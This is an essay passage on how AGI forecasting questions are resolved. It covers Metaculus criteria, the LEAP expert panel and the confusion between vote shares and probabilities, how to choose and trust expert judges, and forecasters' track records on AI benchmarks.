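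A question about whether a company will announce AGI is much easier to resolve. Metaculus's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved No, as did a similar question about whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. Forecasters only had to predict what a company would say, so nobody had to agree on a definition. But a company can announce AGI without having built it, or build it without announcing it, so these questions are much less useful for learning about the technology than for predicting publicity.

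Even an announcement can be hard to classify. Brockman gave only a personal opinion about Astra, so a question about what "OpenAI" claims should specify whether an executive's remark to reporters counts. If it does, one person at a press briefing can decide the outcome. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus accused Huang of something similar, calling Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

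The user dreev, who created another Manifold market, kept the final decision for himself. He wanted to predict the year AI reached human level mentally, without a technicality forcing him to say yes. His guiding idea was the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could use in place of someone who works from home. He told people not to trade until they had asked enough questions for him to complete a list of clarifications.

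Several of those clarifications address weaknesses in the Metaculus criteria. Passing a long, adversarial Turing test is necessary but not sufficient, because a system might stay coherent for only two hours. If the judges recognise the AI only because it's too fast or too clever, that doesn't count against it. A system slower and more expensive than a human worker doesn't qualify. A trader objected that an honest AI would fail the Turing test by admitting what it was. Dreev suggested asking the human participants to pretend to be AIs, so that the admission wouldn't help the judges.

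Dreev was also betting in the market. He promised to explain his reasoning, listen to objections and hand the final decision to somebody else if necessary. These are sensible precautions, but traders still have to decide how far to trust him, and he invited people to look at his other markets first.

### Precise tests or a trusted judge

The Metaculus criteria can be wrong in both directions. Nearly all their tests take a few hours at most, so a system might pass them and still be unable to manage a project for a month. General AI would then count as having arrived before most employers noticed much of a difference. Or AI might take over most office work while both questions remained open, because developers had no interest in Atari games and wouldn't let their models pretend to be human.

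Precise criteria become less relevant as the world changes. In 2020 it was reasonable to treat an exam, a game and a conversation as tests of very different abilities. Language models then got much better at exams and conversation, while much of the field lost interest in Atari games. The author could hardly have foreseen which of his four tests would become easy and which would be neglected. Updating the tests would bring the question closer to what people now care about, but it would also change the question that earlier forecasters had answered.

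Some people have bet on how large this gap will be. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve when the strong question does, based on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that he wouldn't, but they had staked so little play money that the figure is only a hint. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities for itself, might still pass all four tests.

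It's also not entirely clear what the forecasters on Metaculus are predicting. Some probably study each clause and estimate when a system will satisfy it, while others may read only the title and give a date for their own idea of AGI. A median that mixes the two groups is hard to interpret, and people who quote it as "the date of AGI" seldom mention the question's specific criteria, such as assembling a model Ferrari.

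Broad criteria avoid relying on tests that may become obsolete, but they leave traders uncertain about how the judge will apply them. VictorLi's traders had to guess which experts he would listen to, and dreev's had to guess what he would regard as the spirit of the question. Broad criteria can still be the better choice if the judge is trustworthy and explains in advance how he would handle difficult cases. Each explanation works like another written criterion, so dreev's market became more precise as his list of clarifications grew.

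Metaculus began with precise tests but ended up needing judges too. Who those judges will be matters for a question that may stay open for decades. The weak question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200, and its rules don't provide for a replacement if the author can no longer vote.

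## Can a vote of experts stand in for a definition?

Whoever writes a forecasting question can name a panel of judges at the start and let their vote decide, instead of writing tests and calling in judges when the tests cause problems. This method is called *panel resolution*, or intersubjective resolution. The question becomes "Will most members of this panel say that AGI exists?", which has an answer as long as somebody can still survey the members, even if developers ignore Atari games or every benchmark of 2026 has become useless.

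The main example for AGI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its participants are a few hundred specialists in computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does.

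### What the panellists have to agree on

For this question, AGI means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This specifies most of what OpenAI's Charter left open. It replaces the Charter's "humans" with people who are better than nine in ten of their colleagues, and "most" work with 90% of the tasks in each desk job. It also fixes the standard at 2025, so accountants who improve with the help of AI can't raise it.

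The word "every" makes the definition demanding. A system that beat the best lawyers and programmers at everything, but outperformed good psychotherapists on only 85% of their tasks, wouldn't qualify. The cost condition is lenient by comparison. A system that cost $250 to do work a person does for $50 could still count, although few employers would buy it. A model that a developer keeps for its own use doesn't count, however capable it is.

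A direct test would require comparing a system with excellent workers in hundreds of occupations, and nobody has promised to run one. Instead, the panellists will read the definition, think about what they know and vote.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

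A footnote in the same post words the definition differently, referring to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The best human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but this version has no cost limit, and a system could meet it while failing at whole occupations. It also dates AGI from when a system reaches the standard, not from when the panel agrees that one has. The Forecasting Research Institute ties the 80% and 2050 figures directly to the longer definition, so that definition should be used when quoting them.

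### How to read "2050"

The year 2050 is a *conditional* median. It applies only if the panel agrees at some point before 2100, and the median expert sees a 20% chance that it won't. To get the overall probability of agreement by 2050, one multiplies:

$$P(\text{by 2050}) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2050} \mid \text{before 2100}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

So the survey implies a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. But a heading in the Institute's post mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a reader could easily take to mean even odds by that year.

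Even the 40% is only approximate, because the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Forecaster | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Chloe | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **16%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, yet the median forecaster on this panel sees only a 16% chance by 2050. The example is extreme, but we can't rule out a smaller gap in LEAP's results without seeing each person's answers.

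The forecasts may also be too late. In the same wave, the Institute asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is little evidence of how well the panel would vote, because people can be bad at predicting when something will arrive and still recognise it when it does.

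### A 23% chance or 23% of the votes?

The 80% is a forecast about a vote, but such numbers are easily misreported as forecasts about AI. This happened with a question from LEAP's first wave, in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. With moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator that can do nearly all freelance software jobs of up to five days. With rapid progress, it can surpass the best human workers and write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

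The survey asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. But the November 2025 report presented the first figure as a probability, saying that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world most like the rapid scenario.

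Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a share of the votes isn't a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, her chance of winning might be 80% or 90%, not 55%. Similarly, one person might be 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another might be 99% sure, but both should answer 30%.

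titotal, another user of the Effective Altruism Forum, then worked through the problem in detail. The report had mixed up three questions, which have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly.

| Question | Where it appeared | Answer in titotal's example |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The text of the report | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" more often than any other option? | A footnote in the report | 36% |
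| What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself | 35% |

The example simplifies the choice to "rapid" or "not rapid". A forecaster believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her forecast of the panel's verdict is

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361$$

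or about 36%. Most of the difference from 23% comes from false alarms, which have more opportunity to occur because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely. Even if she thought the panel was wrong only 10% of the time in either case, her answer would be 28%.

According to titotal, the verdict forecast matches the forecaster's belief only if she is certain that the panel will be right. That's slightly too strong, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. If the panel missed rapid progress 10% of the time and wrongly declared it 3% of the time, her answer would be 23% again, and you couldn't tell from her answer alone that the errors had cancelled out.

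The AGI question of 2026 is better worded, since it asks for the probability of a majority. But it still asks about the panel's verdict. A forecaster who answers 80%, and who has the same view of the panel as in titotal's example, must believe that the probability of AGI is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} \approx 86\%$$

Someone else might think the chance of AGI is only 60%. They trust the panel to recognise real AGI, but see a 50% chance that it would wrongly declare AGI if there were none. They would also answer 80%.

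False alarms could matter a lot over such a long period. If the panel voted every year from 2027 to 2099 and a single majority were enough, a 1% chance of a mistaken majority in each vote would mean a 52% chance of at least one over the 73 votes. This assumes that errors are independent from year to year, which is unrealistic for a panel that keeps many of its members. Still, a forecaster would want to know how often the panel will vote and whether it can reverse its decision.

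### Recounting the votes

To show what happens when people forecast a share of the votes, titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would if it weren't. According to titotal, the best answer is either 20 or 11 panellists, depending on how LEAP scores the answers. Those two answers roughly fit vote counts of 51 and 11, which are 90% and 20% of 57, but they don't follow from 49 and 13.

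| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid, or isn't | Best answer under squared error | Best answer under absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or 13, as the post says | 21.3 (37%) | 13 (23%) |
| 51 or 11, recalculated | 20.2 (35%) | 11 (19%) |
| Answers given in the post | 20 (35%) | 11 (20%) |

The slip doesn't affect the argument. *Squared error* squares each miss, so it penalizes large misses heavily. The best answer is then the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. With a 77% chance of 11 and a 23% chance of 51, an answer of 20 has an expected penalty of about 283, compared with 368 for an answer of 11. *Absolute error* counts only the size of the miss. An answer of 11 has an expected penalty of 9.2, compared with 14.1 for an answer of 20, because 11 is usually exactly right.

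LEAP scores questions like this by squared error, so the forecaster should answer 20, or 35%, even though she's sure the real number will be either 11 or 51. Probably few people worked this out halfway through a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of that described the scenarios.

The 35% is so close to the 36% for the panel's verdict only because titotal uses 90% and 20% both as the chances of a "rapid" verdict and as the shares of votes for "rapid", and the two can differ. If a forecaster expects 60% of panellists to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't, the majority will always be right. Her forecast of a "rapid" verdict is then 23%, the same as her belief that progress will be rapid, but she should predict that 29% of panellists will choose "rapid".

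Bouchard had asked how one should answer a similar question: what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano in Iceland has erupted again? The figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought that someone who was 51% sure of an eruption should answer 100%. That is right if answers are scored by absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%. So under squared error, if everyone expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, the share they predicted would equal the probability, and the report's wording would have been harmless. Volcanologists can probably be unanimous and correct about an eruption, but it's much harder to imagine a panel managing that for "rapid progress" or AGI.

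### Why ask about the panel at all?

One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, and argued that the method relies on the wisdom of crowds. After Bouchard and titotal pressed the point, the Institute changed the report, which by 2 December 2025 said that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement of the project, now has similar wording.

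The correction makes the report match the survey, but it can't show what the respondents had in mind. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted he had misread the question, and others may have done the same without noticing. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

The Institute had good reasons for involving the panel, as titotal acknowledges. It wants to find out which groups forecast well, so it needs answers it can score, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A survey in December 2030 will at least produce a number to compare with the forecasts.

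Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also gave the example of Bob, who will stubbornly say "rapid" whatever happens. If Bob has to predict what his fellow experts will say, he can still provide useful information, and the Institute can reward him for accuracy. titotal replied that such a prediction mixes Bob's view of AI with his view of the panel. Someone who predicts a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict may think rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will judge it correctly. Or he may have a firm opinion about AI and think the panellists will answer at random.

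Karger added that the criticism did not greatly affect the report, whose five main findings each had several pieces of evidence behind them. titotal accepted this but noted that only a handful of the report's 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, so readers were likely to quote this one.

As a remedy, titotal suggests asking for both kinds of answer. Respondents would first say how likely each scenario is. They would then predict which scenario the panel will choose most often, and what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The Institute could score the predictions about the panel and use the first answers to learn what people believe. The same survey already included an unscored question, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of inventions like electricity. Murphy and colleagues called it "inherently subjective" and offered prizes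 for the best explanations instead.

A survey could just as easily ask experts for both the chance of AGI and the chance that a majority of the panel will say it has arrived. If they put the first at 60% and the second at 80%, readers would learn that the experts expect the panel to announce AGI too readily.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check yet

LEAP normally scores a probability by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 80% gets the best expected score by saying 80%. But LEAP can calculate the score only once the outcome is known, and the AGI question could stay open until 2100. The experts who answered the first wave were 37 on average, so most of them would be over 110 by the time a prize could be paid.

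*Peer prediction* avoids the wait by scoring people's answers against those of other participants. In one version, *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger helped develop, each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of another group of capable forecasters. If she expects that group to think carefully, her best strategy is to think carefully about the question herself.

Another version, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose a panel predicts that 20% of its members will say AGI exists, and 30% actually say so. With a simplified form of the rule, those who said yes get

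$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.20} \approx 0.41$$

and those who said no get $\ln(0.70/0.80) \approx -0.13$. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes that AGI exists will then expect the rest of the panel to underestimate how many people agree with her, so she expects to do best by answering honestly.

Murphy and colleagues named reciprocal scoring and another method, choice matching, as candidates for LEAP. In November 2025 they were still running experiments to decide which to use.

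These methods can make people more honest and more careful, but they can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. If everyone overestimates AI because of the same impressive demonstration, everyone can honestly report the same wrong answer and score well. Reciprocal scoring also works less well once results are public, because a forecaster who has read that the median expert says 80% can predict 80% without thinking about AGI.

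### When the panel changes, misreads or splits

A panel's vote can completely replace a definition for two bettors who agree to treat it as final. They only need to know who votes, when, and what majority decides. But if AGI just means "whatever the panel calls AGI", the panel can't be wrong, and we learn nothing about AI from its vote except what the panellists think of it. LEAP's question avoids this by giving the panellists a definition to apply. The vote is then evidence that a system meets that definition, but the panel can be wrong.

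A large panel has advantages over the Metaculus questions. One eccentric member is much less able to decide the result than on a committee of three. The panellists can also consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the question was written, and they don't need a company to enter its model in a contest.

The panel may not last long enough. The Institute planned to run LEAP until 2028, but the AGI question extends to 2100. The Institute's rules for the 2030 question show how hard it is to replace a panel. If LEAP has changed significantly or is no longer available, the Institute will recruit a new panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy experts. But the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys were about 22% computer scientists, 20% economists, 22% people from industry and 35% policy experts.

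That difference could decide a close vote. Suppose 60% of the computer scientists and industry experts vote yes on AGI, and 40% of the economists and policy experts do. A panel with the planned mix would vote yes, with 51% in favour, while one with the actual mix would vote no, with 49% in favour. In practice the professions may not differ that much. *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between them (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

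Panellists can also read the same words differently. Bouchard thought the "slow progress" scenario described AGI or something close to it. One of the report's authors replied that other people thought AI had already reached that level. People who read the scenario this differently could agree about everything AI can do in 2030 and still vote for different scenarios. The Institute had to drop another question, on AI tutoring in schools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

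LEAP's definition of AGI leaves less room for this than the scenarios do, but the panellists would still have to decide which tasks are "economically useful" and what it means to outperform a good manager or diplomat. This will also get harder with time, because by 2050 they would be comparing AI with the professionals of 25 years earlier, and some of those occupations may have disappeared. Unless somebody keeps samples of those professionals' work, the panellists will have to rely on memory or guess.

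Finally, the panel might split almost evenly for years. A majority rule would still produce a verdict, but a few people changing their minds, retiring or skipping a survey would be enough to turn it from no to yes. The Institute could reduce this problem by publishing the share of yes votes in each survey and asking voters for their reasons. A vote of 51% might mean that nearly everyone sees a borderline case, or that half the panel is certain and the other half thinks the idea is absurd. Bettors would get the same payout in both cases, but anyone trying to learn about AI from the vote would want to know which it was.

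## Who counts as an expert on whether AGI exists?

If changing a few members can turn a panel's verdict from no to yes, whoever picks the members has a lot of power over the result. Calling a system AGI means comparing a machine with people, usually across many kinds of work. AI researchers have mostly studied only the machine, so they are a less obvious choice to judge AGI than seismologists are to judge an earthquake.

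### Four skills that rarely go together

A judge of AGI needs to know how the systems work. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, it took people who understood language models to notice that the test software was discarding the model's reasoning after every move, while most outsiders would have blamed the model.

Measuring human abilities is a separate skill. A psychologist who designs tests would ask who took the test, how hard they tried and whether the scores include people who gave up. ARC Prize's human baseline, for example, excludes those people.

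Most definitions also refer to work, so somebody has to know what the jobs involve. An accountant can tell you how much of her week she spends entering figures and how much she spends finding out why a client's figures don't add up. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody knows more than a few of those firsthand.

Finally, anyone who bets on AGI by 2030 has to turn scattered evidence into a probability. A judge who only has to say whether AGI exists today does not need to forecast, but panels like LEAP ask the same people to forecast and to judge.

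| Profession | What its members usually know | What they usually don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | How developers train models and how models fail | How to test people fairly; what other people's jobs require |
| Psychologist who designs tests | How to compare human abilities | How a model might get a human-looking score by another route |
| Labour economist | How tasks add up to jobs and wages | How models work; the details of each job |
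| Experienced lawyer, nurse or manager | What good work looks like in one field | Every other field, and the technology |
| Superforecaster | How to estimate probabilities | Any of the three subjects in depth |

Some people have two of these skills, and a team can combine more. Hendrycks and his 32 coauthors included both AI researchers and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. But knowing the technology doesn't guarantee agreement even about one system. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve coauthors who work on AI research, evaluation and policy estimated the chance that a particular AI agent would write a paper good enough for a favourable review from the researchers who did the original work. Two of them said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. They all had full details of the software around the agent but didn't know the research questions,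 so part of the spread may come from different guesses about how hard those would be.

### Choosing between experts when you aren't one

Most people who have to choose a judge know less than any of the candidates. The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote about this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't check the technical claims herself. She can still look at five kinds of evidence:

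1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
2. how many other experts agree with each side;
3. what people who can assess expertise think of them, including any formal qualifications;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

A novice may not follow an argument in detail, but she can notice when one side keeps ignoring an objection. Goldman warned, though, that a quick and polished reply may show only that someone is good at debating. In the *Nature* exchange about whether AGI had arrived, both sides answered objections and cited evidence, so this test doesn't favour either of them much. A novice would learn more from a debate in which the experts had to say what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised such a debate for 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried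 group, all of them domain experts, put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. One could run the same exercise on AGI.

The number of experts who hold a view matters only if they reached it somewhat independently. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that learning what a thousand followers think tells you no more than learning what the guru thinks. AI researchers are more independent than that, but they watch the same demonstrations and read the same posts. Neither side has a consensus anyway. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.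 The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% answered that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it impossible. The poll is too small to represent the whole field, but the researchers were given the same definition and still disagreed about whether AGI already exists.

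Qualifications are specific to a field, and there is no degree in recognising AGI. The computer scientists on LEAP have a median of 7,100 academic citations, which shows that other researchers find their work useful. But citations don't measure how well someone can judge competence in other jobs, such as paralegal work.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become something anyone can check later. For example, people who can't calculate the date of a solar eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. A forecast that AI will score 80% on some benchmark can be checked in the same way. The claim "This system is AGI" may not be, because people can know all of a system's scores and still disagree about what "AGI" means.

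### How the panels find their members

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses the simplest rule, inviting people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the group's October 2023 survey, which covered five conferences and a journal. Of the researchers contacted, 2,778 (15%) took part. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%.

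Such a rule stops the organisers from inviting mainly people they agree with, and anyone can check it. Low response rates could still have biased the results, so AI Impacts paid participants and told them little about the content beforehand. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that people with particular views were more likely to respond and found none that would change the results much. Only 7.6% of the participants had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than humans. This should reassure anyone worried about a survey full of enthusiasts, but it also means that most of the experts were giving opinions on a subject they hadn't studied closely. Grace and colleagues say that their participants "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

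Even within this one profession, the result depends on who is surveyed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. A conference that drew more authors from Asia would therefore shift the survey's result even if no researcher changed their forecast.

Expert surveys may also miss the people who know the most advanced systems. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on AI Impacts' fourth survey, which ran in December 2024. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed the remaining 1,580. They think the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which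 it recruits. They didn't publish the results until September 2026, so the experts had answered before most of the systems then being debated appeared.

LEAP's organisers sought prominent people instead. Murphy and colleagues compiled separate lists for computer science, economics, industry and policy, which included highly cited authors, contributors to leading models, people who attend economics conferences on AI and research staff at policy institutes. They added the people on *TIME*'s lists of the most influential people in AI, and invited another 172 whom earlier invitees had recommended. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts whom politicians and journalists would be likely to consult, and this method selects for them, but prominence in AI policy doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI.

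Response rates also differed between the groups. Of the 1,640 people on the extended industry list, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with 96 of 881 (10.9%) on the policy list. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving each profession equal weight in the results, but the weighting can't show how the other 96.5% of the industry list would have answered.

Organisers choose superforecasters by their forecasting results, so nobody has to assess their academic or professional qualifications. Most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned the title on a public website, Good Judgment Open.

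The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared the two kinds of expertise. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes superforecasters and experts as groups with different claims to knowledge about humanity's future. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts so that they could argue and revise their answers again. Many of the experts came from fields other than AI because the tournament also covered nuclear war and pandemics. At least 23 specialised in AI, but only five of these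 answered the question about AGI.

| Panel | How people get in | Size | Who is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | A recent paper at one of six AI venues | 2,778 | Skilled forecasters; every profession outside AI |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | The same | 1,580 | The same, plus staff of the leading companies |
| LEAP's experts | Prominence in computer science, economics, the AI industry or AI policy | 339 | Psychologists; people who do most of the jobs in question |
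| XPT | A forecasting record, or expertise relevant to existential risk | 169 | AI specialists who answered the AGI question (five) |

None of these organisers set out to recruit psychologists who test human abilities, or lawyers, teachers and managers who know their own work. That's reasonable for a survey about AI progress, but it leaves out two of the four skills needed to judge whether AGI exists.

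### How accurate they have been

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI's scores on three benchmarks and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

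| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups expected much slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters did worse on all four forecasts. But the experts' advantage is smaller than it looks. On the squared-error scale described earlier, where 1 is the worst possible score, superforecasters scored 0.95 on the Olympiad forecast and experts scored 0.84, so both did very badly. A single mistake about how fast language models would improve could also explain all four errors, so they don't count as four separate failures.

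The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there the optimism was mistaken. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

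Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't clearly beat predicting that trends would continue.

LEAP has a shorter record, which so far shows the same pattern. In late 2025 its members forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published those forecasts. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating"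 progress. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, which makes the error somewhat less dramatic, but the forecast was still bad because AI reached the score expected for the end of 2030 within months.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

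AI Impacts' surveys are harder to check because they ask when something will be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to, and nobody will find out if no lab tries. Grace and colleagues still see signs of inaccuracy in the answers. The forecasts differ so much that most of them must be far from the truth, and they also depend on wording. The expected wait for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years when participants named a year for each given probability, and 34 years when they named a probability for each given year. One forecast may already have failed. Participants in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. If OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, they greatly overestimated how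 long the mathematics would take.

### Would a good forecaster make a good judge?

A good record of predictions doesn't by itself qualify someone to judge whether AGI exists. A bookmaker may be excellent at predicting which novel will win the Booker Prize without being any good at judging novels, because he only has to know what the judges like.

Forecasting tournaments reward something similar. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the experts who write the questions take care to make them unambiguous and measurable, while real situations are messier. A superforecaster's record therefore shows how well she predicts answers once someone else has decided what counts as one. It includes few cases in which she had to decide whether a vague word applied, because the organisers would have rewritten or rejected those questions. We also have little reason to assume that her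 skill would carry over to such cases, since *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that forecasting skill doesn't always carry over even from one subject to another.

The XPT's AGI question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, and the five domain experts gave it 9%. If Bostrom says yes by then, the experts will score better, but that could be because they understood AI, understood Bostrom, or were lucky. If his idea of AGI is unusually strict, the superforecasters could score better even if most people think AGI has arrived.

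In the XPT, people's accuracy on short-term questions didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about the long-term risks. Nobody can even build up a record of applying a disputed word like "AGI" correctly, because there is no answer key.

A poor forecasting record is still a reason for caution. Someone who has repeatedly been surprised by AI may have a mistaken idea of how it works, and could rely on the same idea when asked what a new system can do.

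### Five minutes with a stranger

In Turing's test, the judges are people with no special knowledge. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which one was human. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the human half the time.

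| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 playing a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B playing a persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 has the same knowledge and ability to reason with or without these instructions, but it passed only with the persona. The judges were therefore measuring how convincingly it acted, not its general intelligence. ELIZA, which mostly turns people's statements back into questions, fooled nearly a quarter of the judges, slightly more than GPT-4o did.

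Longer conversations would give the judges more chances to expose the machine. If each good question has a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a judge with time for four questions would succeed about 34% of the time, and one with time for 25 would succeed about 93% of the time. Judges could also return to an earlier topic to check whether the answers are consistent. Longer conversations help only if the machine has weaknesses that questions can reveal.

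Expert judges would waste fewer questions. Many people in such experiments make small talk, which language models are good at. Someone familiar with the models might instead give a strange instruction and see whether the other party obeys it. But developers could train later models to resist such tricks.

Even the best interrogators in a Turing test would only be judging which party is human. A different task would suit lay judges better. For example, a teacher or a shop manager could work with a system for a month and report which parts of their job it can do.

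### Judges with something to gain

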